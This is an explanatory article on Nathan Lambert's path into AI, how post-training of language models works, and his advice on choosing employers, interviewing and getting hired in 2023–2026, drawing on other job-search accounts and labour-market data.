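# Nathan Lambert's career advice on open machine learning and post-training research

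## Who Nathan Lambert is and what post-training research involves

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who writes Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models with over 80,000 subscribers, and directs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for open research on post-training. Post-training is everything a developer does to make a language model useful and well behaved after it has learned to predict text. Lambert led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, until the start of June 2026. Since 2023 he has also written essays on how to find a job in AI, whether to work at a laboratory that publishes its methods, and how to build a research career. His advice draws heavily on his own career, which began outside AI.

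### From microrobots to language models

Lambert studied electrical and computer engineering at Cornell, according to AI Engineer's *Nathan Lambert*, a conference speaker page. In August 2017 he started a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, on microelectromechanical systems, machines small enough to make on a silicon chip. Interconnects' *My path into AI*, an essay from May 2025, gives the fullest account of what came next. The buzz at Berkeley's orientation events persuaded Lambert to work on AI, so he asked to join the groups of Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two prominent professors of robot learning there. Both politely said no. For most of the first year he had no other lead. He took classes, struggled through papers and knew hardly anyone on the AI side of the department.

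Lambert's opening came in February 2018, when his adviser, Kristofer Pister, connected him with Roberto Calandra, a postdoctoral researcher in Levine's group who wanted to try machine learning on Pister's microrobots. One idea was to search for better leg shapes in simulation and then make the best ones in silicon. Lambert put the collaboration ahead of everything else, but many of the experiments failed, he missed a conference deadline, and he finished the paper only in winter 2019. He calls it "a little bit of a janky paper". Calandra then invited him along for a 2019 internship at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, and a second internship at DeepMind followed. Lambert thinks the FAIR invitation was lucky and came earlier than he deserved. He taught constantly to pay for his degree and finished it in 2022 without a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading AI conferences.

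Lambert tells this as an outsider's story. He was an outsider by the standards of Berkeley's AI group, but not by most others, since he had a place in a famous department, an adviser with the right contact and two internships that most applicants never get. The part of his experience that applies to other people is that someone with skills in a neighbouring field can sometimes use them to get into AI, if an AI researcher happens to need that field.

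Lambert wanted a research job in industry and got one suitable offer, from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains software for them. He started in May 2022 and spent the first months on minor contributions to an image-generation library, some research on responsible AI, and a reinforcement-learning project that needed more engineers than the company was going to hire. In 2025 he described this period as practising good habits, but in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, from June 2026, he says he wasted his time until ChatGPT came out.

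ChatGPT, which appeared on 30 November 2022, was built partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that trains a model towards answers people prefer. Nine days later, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (Lambert, 2022) explained the method to a general technical audience. Lambert had never implemented RLHF or read a whole paper on it, and he wrote the post with colleagues in about a week, mostly to learn. It went viral, stayed among the top search results for years, and led Hugging Face to form a team around its success.

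Lambert's explanation is that surprisingly few people do the obvious thing, even when everyone can see that it needs doing. There is some truth to that, but he had also written about 70 blog posts since February 2019 and had spent his doctorate on reinforcement learning, so he had years of preparation before the week of writing. He wrote when a famous new product had no good explainer of its key method, and other people now rush to fill gaps like that.

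By mid-2023 Lambert had grown dissatisfied with his work at Hugging Face. His team was nine time zones away, and he felt the other engineers were contributing more than he was. That summer he gave a tutorial on RLHF at the ICML conference in Hawaii, where he met Luca Soldaini of Ai2, who said the institute was hiring. After a job search that brought several other offers, Lambert joined Ai2 in October 2023. He thinks he got the job largely because he was excited about reinforcement-learning work that appealed to Ai2 and that nobody already there was likely to do.

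Lambert acknowledges that his reputation in these years didn't match his technical contribution. The Stanford professor Chris Manning credited him with "saving DPO", a training method described below, because of two models on which Lambert says he had little direct technical impact. He also attributes much of his rise to timing. Established scientists were moving to companies that don't publish just as public interest in AI surged, so the few who kept talking publicly got the attention. A newcomer who copies Lambert's habits won't have the same conditions.

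### What post-training does to a model

After its first stage of training, a language model is called a base model. It only predicts the next piece of text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) names three methods for making it useful: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024, uses all three in that order. Lambert had started recruiting colleagues for it that summer, with the goal of post-training Meta's published Llama 3.1 base model better than Meta had.

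For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) began with data. They surveyed public collections, generated new prompts for skills where open models lagged, and ended up with about 23 million prompts. They then removed material that overlapped with the tests, since a model trained on test questions gets a misleadingly high score. They dropped 11.3 percent of one set of mathematics problems for this reason.

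Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer that a person or a stronger model wrote, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. This stage teaches the model to respond to requests at all, and starts teaching it to do mathematics, write code and refuse dangerous requests.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. Classic RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Tülu 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the reward model. DPO trains the language model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers, relative to a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. DPO was attractive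 mainly because it took less computing time. In the team's comparison, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine, while the reinforcement-learning alternative took about 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower, though nobody had tuned it much. By then, language models did the judging, so the "human" in human feedback had become a loose term.

RLVR replaces judgement with a check. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one, or tests whether the reply really has the three paragraphs that the prompt asked for. The training then maximises

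v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where v is 10 if answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 if it isn't. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from where it began the stage, and β sets the price of drifting. That price matters: when Lambert and colleagues set β low, the model tended to drift further and its average score across all the tests usually fell.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Data prepared | Average score, 8B model | Grade-school maths, 8B model |
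|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers to imitate | 939,344 prompts | 60.6 | 76.2 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one marked better | 354,192 comparisons | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| RLVR | Automatic checks of its own answers | 29,946 prompts | 65.1 | 87.6 |

The scores are for the smallest version, which has 8 billion parameters. It beat Meta's post-trained model of the same size, which averaged 62.9, but not Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which averaged 66.5. The 70-billion-parameter version beat both of its counterparts. RLVR, the part that made the paper famous, raised the small model's average by only 0.4 points and did not change the 70-billion model's. Its gains were in the skills it targeted. Much of the method's reputation comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which two months later centred the training of its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind.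 Lambert concedes that Ai2, which had been doing similar work, was too slow to react.

Inventing algorithms is a very small part of the work in a post-training project. Researchers and engineers also have to trace where each dataset came from, discard those with doubtful licences, and build tests, including a second set that nobody looks at during development. They have to find software bugs too. The Tülu team attributed a puzzling gap between its own training runs to a widely used library that averaged errors wrongly when it split up a batch. Others keep the processors busy. The last stage of training the largest Tülu 3 model took 46 hours on 256 processors. A person at home can learn the methods on small models but cannot practise running training at that scale.

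Post-training also involves coordination, which became Lambert's speciality. While working to finish Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, he sent 40 percent more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 and won an in-house award called "The Cat Herder". In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects podcast from June 2026, he argues that complicated post-training is largely a matter of managing an organisation. He thinks Tülu 3 had three clean stages partly because Ai2 couldn't run a bigger organisation. When Lambert writes about what makes a good hire, he has in mind a team with many interdependent tasks and a deadline, so his advice may apply less well to a lone theorist.

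The recipe, meaning the ordered set of data, training stages and settings that produces a finished model, has since changed a lot. In 2026, several leading developers train specialist models for areas such as mathematics or coding, then teach a single model to match them all. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) says that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress in 18 months. Estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which he showed at Cornell, put post-training and reinforcement learning at 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55 percent in late 2026. This growth helps explain why employers want these skills so badly. Lambert warned in the same talk that it is also moving a complete frontier recipe out of reach for groups without a great deal of money.

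### Open, closed and what a researcher may publish

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Fully open models, such as Ai2's Olmo, also come with their training data and code, so other people can repeat or alter the training. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, stay on their owners' servers, and outsiders can only send them requests. Openness is a matter of degree. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, and Tülu 3, which Lambert lists as fully open, is built on a Llama base model that is only open-weight.

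The distinction determines what a researcher can show for a year's work. Suppose someone at Ai2 finds a better mixture of training data. Ai2 releases the mixture, the code and the resulting model, with that person's name on the paper, and a stranger can rerun the experiment. At a company that releases only weights, the same person can point to the model and perhaps to a technical report, but the mixture usually stays private. At a closed lab, which keeps most of its methods and weights private, the improvement goes into a product and outsiders can't tell who made it. These companies compete on their recipes, so they have good reason to keep them secret. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by users' votes, had publicly available post-training data.

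An open lab, by contrast, lets its researchers publish methods, code or models. The separate term "frontier lab" refers to a developer of the most capable models. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* (January 2026), Lambert's list of frontier labs consists of Google's Gemini team, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of them closed in this sense.

### Where the advice appears and what Lambert stands to gain

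That January essay ends with a list of earlier posts that Lambert calls "life thoughts". He sends them to people who ask for career advice, because he has no time to answer each person well. Including the January essay, there are seven, all tagged "life" on Interconnects. The first was *Behind the curtain*, on the mood in AI in April 2023, followed by *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)* that October and *Why I build open language models* in October 2024. *My path into AI*, *How I Write* and *Burning out* came out in 2025.

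Lambert also gives career advice in podcasts and interviews. The last roughly eight minutes of the Timbers podcast are about careers, and Lawfare carries an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk that is billed as offering "unconventional career advice for the AI age". His four-and-a-half-hour conversation with the interviewer Lex Fridman, which Raschka describes in *State of AI 2026 with Sebastian Raschka, Nathan Lambert, and Lex Fridman*, has practical advice near the end. All of this advice comes from one well-placed person's experience and what he has seen while hiring and mentoring, rather than from survey research.

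Lambert also has a professional and financial interest in the subject. He has recruited for Ai2, an open lab. The January 2026 essay partly advertises jobs on his team there, and Timbers is one of the people he brought in. His newsletter sells subscriptions. According to Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), about 900 of its 70,000 subscribers were paying, and the business account had stayed near zero for months because he put the money back in. The same post discloses advisory agreements with Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations made by human experts. Lambert says he signed to learn how frontier labs approach post-training and would quit if he couldn't speak his mind. According to the newsletter's "about" page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, both roles are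 paid and began in June 2026. He was also a paid adviser to the investment firm Tola Capital in 2024. He takes no advertising and invests only in index funds.

The agreements with Arcee and Mercor came after all seven essays, so they can't have shaped them. Lambert's incentive to promote open work is older and stronger. His reputation, readership and present job all depend on an open research community, and each capable person who joins it makes his own projects easier. His choice to work in the open suggests he is sincere, since he says a closed lab or a well-funded startup would have been simpler for him and his family. But a reader with debts and no newsletter would face different risks in making the same choice.

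## Choosing among seven AI employers in 2023

Lambert left Hugging Face when AI companies were eager to hire people with his experience. In October 2023 he wrote on Interconnects that jobs in language models were plentiful while hiring for everything else was "on ice (but thawing)". Few people had done RLHF, and he had just spent eight months setting it up at Hugging Face. He expected that scarcity to ease within about six months.

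Lambert wanted to keep learning about both the science and the engineering of RLHF, and he wanted an employer open enough to let him continue his newsletter and podcast. He didn't want to be a founder, a founding engineer (one of the first engineers at a startup), a cog in a large company, or an employee of an organization that doesn't share its work.

Lambert's first goal ruled out many jobs because many companies wanted someone to build their first RLHF system, which would have repeated the work he had just done. Even fewer jobs offered openness. According to Lambert, all positions at Google DeepMind were for the Gemini model or for work that would feed into it within a year. In *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market*, Sebastian Ruder, an established language researcher who went on the job market around the same time and chose Cohere, also described research as becoming more applied.

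Lambert made little effort to join OpenAI or Anthropic, the two most famous closed labs. He thought OpenAI already had plenty of RLHF experts and looked like "no blog territory". He made a "soft attempt" at Anthropic, which seemed to be hiring few researchers. So he didn't turn down an offer from either lab in 2023 to do open work.

### Why he chose Ai2

The table follows Lambert's own order, from the most academic employer to the least.

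| Employer | Outcome | What attracted Lambert | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere for AI, Cohere's research group | Rejection after onsite interviews | Small, strong team that needed a reinforcement-learning person | Team not central to the company's product |
| Ai2 | Offer, which he took | Commitment to understanding how language models work | Loosely defined role |
| Scale AI, a supplier of training data | Verbal offer | More RLHF data than anyone else doing such research | Little rapport with the people; long hours |
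| Mosaic, a model-training startup that Databricks had just bought | Offer | Solid team, likely to keep releasing some models | Openness and motivation might fall after the sale |
| Meta, Llama team | Rejection after onsite interviews | Work on the best open models | Big company, big team |
| Google DeepMind | Lambert withdrew | Unmatched computing and software | Secrecy; vague description of the work |
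| Contextual AI, a startup selling models to businesses | Verbal offer | Half technical job, half science communication, with founders he knew | An awful commute |

Lambert's stated goals decided only some of these cases. Cohere for AI and Meta made the decision for him. Google DeepMind fell short on openness because it was the most closed-off company he talked to, and he struggled to find out what he would be doing there. With Databricks, his concern was future openness. Lambert reasoned that its best customers for machine learning would be companies already spending heavily on its data products, so it would have less reason than Mosaic to give models away. He had also seen almost every AI company become less open in recent years.

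Lambert also turned down offers from Scale AI and Contextual AI, though not because of doubts about openness. Scale AI was probably the most exciting of the seven employers on paper, but he didn't click with the people he met and didn't want the hours at that stage of his life. That decision fits the advice he gave on Interconnects in January 2026, to choose a job for the people more than for the content of the work. He turned down Contextual AI because of the commute, and thinks he might well have joined if its office had been in San Francisco.

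Lambert also made exceptions to his own criteria. He had excluded large companies but interviewed onsite at Meta because he thought anyone who cared about open science had to consider it. He counted a vague job description against Google DeepMind, but the Ai2 role was also vague, somewhere between advising, engineering and research of his own choosing. He seems to have seen the vagueness at Ai2 as freedom, since the institute had started late on RLHF and wanted someone to help it understand the method. Openness seems to have mattered most to him, because he was willing to overlook faults in open organizations that he wouldn't accept elsewhere.

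Lambert admits that even with clear goals, he "happily wasted plenty of time" on companies whose shares might have made him rich. He doesn't say what any of the seven would have paid, so it's unclear how much the choice cost him.

On his first anniversary at Ai2, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* that the work had been exactly what he would have wanted and expected. He had some reason to sound pleased, since the same essay urged experienced people to join open projects, but he did stay until 2026. He also warned there that Meta might stop releasing models at any time, which suggests that an offer from the Llama team would have carried the same risk as the one from Databricks. In 2025 he guessed on Interconnects that a frontier lab would have "swamped" him "out of career growth". That is plausible because his career rests on public writing, but nobody can check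 it.

### What the jobs paid, then and since

The salaries Lambert reported in 2023 come from the top of the market. OpenAI was offering leading researchers a base salary of about $1 million. Packages for new PhDs had topped out at $500,000 to $600,000 before ChatGPT, but by October 2023 the best of them could get about $850,000. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a roughly similar figure, with top software engineers' packages above $700,000 around 2023.

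Pay for star researchers has since risen far above these figures. Konrad (2025) reports in *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle* that by July 2025 they could command more than $10 million a year to change teams. Meta was also reported that summer to be offering $100 million signing bonuses. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making such offers, according to 宁 (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the number combined several kinds of pay.

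Company accounts are better evidence than leaks. In 2025, OpenAI's British subsidiary gave its 110 employees £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares. That averages about £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The average includes sales and policy staff, and pay varies widely, with researchers earning the most.

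The rise looks smaller for new PhDs. Alisa Liu, whose 2026 search is described below, writes of negotiating "million-dollar salaries" but gives no figures for her own offers. Taken literally, that is not much above Lambert's $850,000. Eligibility has changed more. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), a March advertisement, offered research jobs with a base salary of $295,000, plus shares, and didn't require a doctorate. The jobs were mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates who had done well in mathematics or programming contests. A doctoral student living on a stipend of about $40,000, the figure in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), gives up a lot of income by staying.

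About two-thirds of the London package was shares. 宁 points out that an employee can spend a salary every month, but shares in a private company are worth something only when somebody offers cash for them. If a large company hires away a startup's leaders without buying the startup, the ordinary employees may find that their options are worth nothing. Anyone comparing the startups Lambert rejected with a salaried job at a nonprofit would have to discount the startups' shares for that risk.

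High pay hasn't kept researchers from leaving. Lambert wrote in 2023 that he had seen top researchers join companies and leave within six months. 宁 cites figures from the data provider People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over one year. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was 0.8 years, but its research staff had grown by about 150 percent. If that growth took a year, at least three in five of them were new, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left.

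### What the interviews tested

Lambert found his 2023 interviews light. He had some coding tests, but mostly he talked about research and tried to work out whether he would fit. For the technical part he told readers to learn three things. One was how attention works in code. Attention is the step in which a language model decides how much each earlier piece of text matters to the current one, and its core is a single line of algebra:

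softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each row of Q describes the information relevant to one piece of text, each row of K describes the information a piece contains, and each row of V holds the information it passes on. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of pieces. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each row of Q or K, keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. A candidate should be able to write this from memory and keep the model from using later text.

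Lambert's second topic was training on several processors, including estimating memory use. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes just to store its weights at two bytes each. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, can cut that to about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. The third topic was regularization, techniques such as dropout and weight decay that discourage a model from memorising its training data. Lambert also advised candidates to prepare a different story for each company about what they would work on there. Many interviewers had looked at the code and models listed on his CV, and he found these easier to discuss than messy research projects.

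New PhDs in 2026 had to prepare for more topics in interviews. Liu was tested most often, by far, on coding machine-learning components. Adila's *What I Learned from My Industry Job Search as a CS PhD* also ranks this first, followed by finding bugs in machine-learning code. Both had to know about GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm now common in post-training. Adila also practised writing a KV cache, which stores a model's earlier calculations so that it can generate text faster. Liu also had rapid-fire questions, pencil-and-paper mathematics, and behavioural interviews about how she had handled situations at work. She failed her first behavioural interview because she hadn't prepared any stories.

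This difference is probably due in part to Lambert's job, reputation and rare speciality, which gave companies less need to examine him. Still, the core of his list remains relevant. Liu says writing and debugging a transformer, the network design built around attention, is the exercise most worth practising until it is automatic. She advises practising with AI assistance switched off, as in the interviews, because candidates underestimate how much they rely on it.

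General programming puzzles may matter less in research interviews than they once did. *Landing Your ML PhD Dream Job*, an account of a 2021 search, attributes most of its author's six rejections to them. Adila got mostly easy puzzles, with hard ones only in interviews for research jobs close to a product.

### Lambert's first search and Liu's

Lambert's own job search, at the end of his doctorate in 2022, is the fairer comparison with Liu's. He published a popular account of it with a timeline of his interviews, and the lessons he carried into 2023 were to build a network, be proactive, be visible and stay positive. He gave more detail to Jordan Sale of Rora, a firm that negotiates pay for job candidates and had helped him with the Hugging Face offer. *A Fireside Chat with a Machine Learning Researcher from Hugging Face* (Sale, 2023) reports that he chose industry because he was burned out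 on academia and thought companies now had the more exciting experiments. He credited both his contacts and his field, since he and colleagues in a fashionable area found work while people in less sought-after areas struggled.

Two things helped Lambert negotiate with Hugging Face. After the offer arrived, he wrote a plan of what he would accomplish there, which he thinks made him look more capable. He also decided in advance what to tell the company and when. Rora sells this kind of help, so its account of a happy client is partly an advertisement, but Liu, who had nothing to sell, reached much the same view of negotiation.

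Liu finished a six-year doctorate in language processing at the University of Washington and borrowed Lambert's timeline format for *Notes on the Industry Job Search* (Liu, 2026). She had 57 interviews with 11 companies, about five for each. She also had 46 calls with recruiters and 16 conversations after offers, for a total of 119, not counting informal networking. She charts the outcomes but doesn't total her offers or say how many applications she sent. The 2021 account describes 104 interviews with 30 companies in ten weeks, between three and four for each, and offers after six of seven onsite rounds.

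Liu and Lambert agree on how to get a first interview. Liu writes that candidates sometimes need someone inside the company to vouch for them. Adila, who found openings by messaging people and meeting them at the NeurIPS conference, warns that an application through a company's website may be one of hundreds. Liu and Lambert also each had a recognisable speciality. Liu's was tokenization, the way a model's software splits text into pieces, and she thinks working on it consistently for two years helped her stand out.

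Liu's account then differs from Lambert's. She found that companies tested technical skill much more than research experience, and she treated studying as a full-time job. She watched a whole Stanford lecture course, then often had about three days to prepare for each interview. She says the studying made her a better researcher, but she was also "stressed, miserable, and not functioning" in the rest of her life for several months. Her advice on pay is blunter than Lambert's. She says candidates should always negotiate because companies deliberately leave room in their first offers, as recruiters told her. Before every call, she wrote down what she would and wouldn't reveal.

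Openness, a major factor in Lambert's choice, hardly figures in the newer accounts. Adila weighed offers by individual impact on the organisation, the chance to learn from colleagues, and research fit. Liu announced that she was joining OpenAI, according to *Avoid Job‑Hunting Pitfalls*, a summary of her post by the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. A reader can set goals first, as Lambert did, and still arrive at different ones.

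Both of them started from strong positions. Liu's advisers were Yejin Choi and Noah Smith, two of the best-known professors in her field. Her résumé, *Alisa Liu CV*, also lists work with Google, Nvidia and Ai2, and a $150,000 research grant from OpenAI in 2024. Accounts like hers are good evidence of how companies hire, since a company is likely to give other new PhDs similar tests and leave similar room to negotiate in their first offers. But people whose searches fail seldom publish a timeline, so these accounts are a poor guide to a candidate's chances.

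In *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS'24*, Kyunghyun Cho (2024), a professor at New York University, described late-stage PhD students and postdocs, some of them his own, at the December 2024 conference, held between Lambert's search and Liu's. They were anxious and frustrated about a job market quite unlike the one they had expected when they applied to graduate school. Lambert, by contrast, could reject a good job over a commute because he had three other offers. For someone with one offer, the more useful part of his method is listing what they wouldn't accept before the offer comes.

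## Getting hired early in a career: the advice of January 2026

In January 2026 Lambert hoped to add an engineer and a researcher to Ai2's post-training team, and on the 30th he published *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* on Interconnects. Finishing the recipes for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 had been very hard on the team. He ideally wanted people with a doctorate or about as many years in technology, but he would also accept a junior engineer with some experience and the right temperament. He described AI hiring as opaque to established workers and hard for newcomers to break into, and warned that advice like his might need revising every year or two.

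### Why coding agents favour senior staff

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Lambert argued that a team using them can add small features to a shared code library much faster than before, but someone has to decide which ones belong there, or the library fills up with minor additions. Making that decision well takes years of working on complicated systems. He therefore expected a team to gain more from giving agents to senior people than from hiring juniors, and said he had recently changed his mind about this. Because agents "push the humans up the org chart", he wrote, engineers now need to learn to design systems and researchers need to learn to run a lab.

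In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani repeats an example from Scott Hanselman of Microsoft that shows what experience adds. A program has a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations finish in the wrong order. The agent adds a short pause, which hides the fault without removing it. A senior developer notices this, but a junior one releases the code without reviewing it, and the site later crashes.

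Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Agents made coding more productive, but software output and employment did not change to match. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more proposed changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Experienced engineers usually do much of the reviewing, so the finding also supports Lambert's argument.

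Employment figures fit it too. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025. It found that employment fell by 16 percent in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while it held steady for experienced workers. The paper describes this as consistent with an effect of AI, which is weaker than proof. The gap hasn't closed since. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, published in October 2026, reported that US software listings were up 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment was down 20 percent.

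These figures cover the whole software trade, and the labs Lambert's readers most want to join may be an exception. Modern Descartes' *Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and many other top companies still compete fiercely for junior talent. OpenAI's March advertisement for recent graduates, described above, is consistent with this. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*, that smaller businesses are hiring too. A newcomer who hears only that the market prefers senior people might give up on employers that are still hiring.

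If every firm hires only senior engineers, nobody trains the next ones. emptysqua.re's *junior engineers tragedy of the commons* explains why firms might still hire only seniors. A company that trains juniors pays for their slow years, and a rival can hire them away once they are useful. Lambert concedes that the market looks short-sighted and is brutal for junior people, but a small nonprofit team with a model to finish can't do much about that.

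### Junior engineers and obsession

Lambert looks first for junior engineers with "an almost fanatical obsession with making progress", both in their own understanding and in the model's performance. He argues that people learn to train models only by doing it, and that catching up takes a lot of hard work in one narrow area until the newcomer owns it. A junior engineer with enough motivation can become valuable quickly, but without it, he wrote, the role is "almost replaceable with coding agents (or will be soon)".

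Ten months later, that claim looks stronger for some kinds of work than for others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also completed and scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that on METR's original tasks, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A junior engineer who only carries out well-specified tasks is competing with models that keep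 getting better at that kind of work.

The results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for newer ones such as Opus 5.5. OpenAI has said that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantifies that gap. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

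So the evidence supports Lambert on routine coding, but the agents lack judgement rather than motivation. Like most junior engineers, they are short of judgement about what is worth building and whether a result is any good. Obsession helps if it leads someone to develop that judgement sooner.

Lambert's own evidence suggests it may also do the opposite. Three months before the hiring essay, in Interconnects' *Burning out*, he described an industry in which people boast of working "996" (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), and he counted himself among its work addicts. As he became more burned out over the next Olmo model, his writing got worse and he was less able to spot technical dead ends. He argued that overwork pushes people into narrower and less creative approaches. An employer who selects for obsession will tend to hire the people most at risk of this narrowing.

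Lambert sees the conflict, and in the hiring essay he mentions the downsides of the pace and says he doesn't intend to keep it up indefinitely. He says he goes along with it because training general models has become "an all-in or all-out domain". Two years earlier, someone could make a real difference by playing around with one part of the process. By late 2025, whole teams were coordinating work that one or two people used to manage, and a half-hearted effort would produce an expensive model that nobody would use.

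Lambert compares the work to elite sport. He rowed for Cornell in a team that won three championships in four years, and he says 20 hours of training a week on top of full-time study can feel easy to someone who loves it. A reader who had rowed at a British university replied on Interconnects that those hours felt manageable because the programme had rest built in, whereas AI has no off-season. Another reader, a doctoral student, had spent that Saturday catching up on post-training for an internship while working on four or five papers, and felt the alternative was to be shut out of interesting projects. Someone with small children or a second job may care just as much but not have Saturdays free to work.

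### Junior researchers and evidence

Lambert gives junior researchers more grace, mainly because they work in educational institutions rather than the tech economy. He wants them to obsess over something different, namely backing up their claims. If a student found that a new mixture of training data improved a model, Lambert would ask why. If the student answered that test scores went up, he would ask whether they also go up in his own team's testing software. He thinks this habit also makes researchers faster at trying new ideas.

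He also wants depth before breadth. He says too many early-career researchers make small contributions to many projects before they have shown anyone, including themselves, that they can pursue one question to its conclusion. This standard is easier for a candidate to act on than fanaticism, because a stranger can read a careful set of experiments and judge whether the conclusion holds, and there's no similar test for fanaticism. When Lambert first spoke to Florian Brand, who now helps him follow open models, Brand said he had been "fully obsessed with LLMs" since ChatGPT came out. Lambert says people notice when this is honest, but now that he has published the line, any applicant can repeat it.

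### What gets an applicant noticed

Lambert thinks a single excellent blog post can show rare understanding. An explanation reveals whether its writer knows how the parts fit together, and an employer can read it in ten minutes. In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, a 2025 interview, he mentions someone working in computer vision whose post about an RLHF method caught his attention. The ideas don't have to be new. He told ChinaTalk that almost all writing repackages information, and that readers respond to the writer's voice and perspective, which mostly take practice.

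Lambert says a single post of "AI slop" will kill an application. If a model wrote the explanation, it doesn't show that the applicant understands the subject, and posting it suggests they can't tell good work from bad. The rule is harsh on people who used a model only to tidy their English, since a hurried reader may not see the difference. Fluent explainers will probably count for less anyway as models write better. A post that reports the applicant's own experiment, with working code, is harder to fake.

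Sustained contributions to open-source software are a second way to get hired. They show that a person can work in a large codebase and produce changes its maintainers accept. Lambert also recommends open research groups such as EleutherAI, but he has seen many more people succeed through code. Even so, few succeed, because most people lack the hardware to test changes to popular language-model libraries and most give up too early. He suggests that a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer costing about $4,000, is enough to run tiny models and contribute to Hugging Face's libraries. That is a tenth of the $40,000 doctoral stipend mentioned earlier, but many people without a stipend can't afford it.

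Coding agents make these contributions easier to write, so maintainers now face a flood of poor AI-written proposals, and good ones are harder to notice. Lambert says standing out will take "class, creativity, humanity, and patience". The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found inside companies suggest that volunteer maintainers, with more code to check, may also have less time for unknown contributors. An applicant might do better to fix one awkward bug and explain the fix well than to submit twenty features.

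Lambert deliberately made readers of the hiring essay find his email address. He says the best cold emails show that the sender learned from the recipient's work or used it, and prompt the recipient to act. Praise gives the recipient nothing to act on. For example, an applicant to his team might have written that they had rerun one stage of Olmo's post-training and found that a setting in the published script wasted memory, and attached a correction. Lambert could have checked the correction in a few minutes and learned something about how the applicant works.

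Lambert goes too far when he says that people get no response because they didn't format the email correctly. He doesn't have time to answer everyone who asks him for career advice, and good emails must sometimes go unanswered for the same reason.

Lambert calls being a middle author on too many papers a small but clear negative signal for a junior researcher. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, while a middle author may have run experiments for three months or attended one meeting. Many such papers suggest breadth without depth, so he tells students to decline invitations to join more of them. That can be difficult when the person asking is their supervisor. The advice is also harder to follow in post-training, where a project like Tülu 3 needs many people and most of them have to be middle authors. A student in that position can make their contribution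 visible in other ways, such as writing up the part they built.

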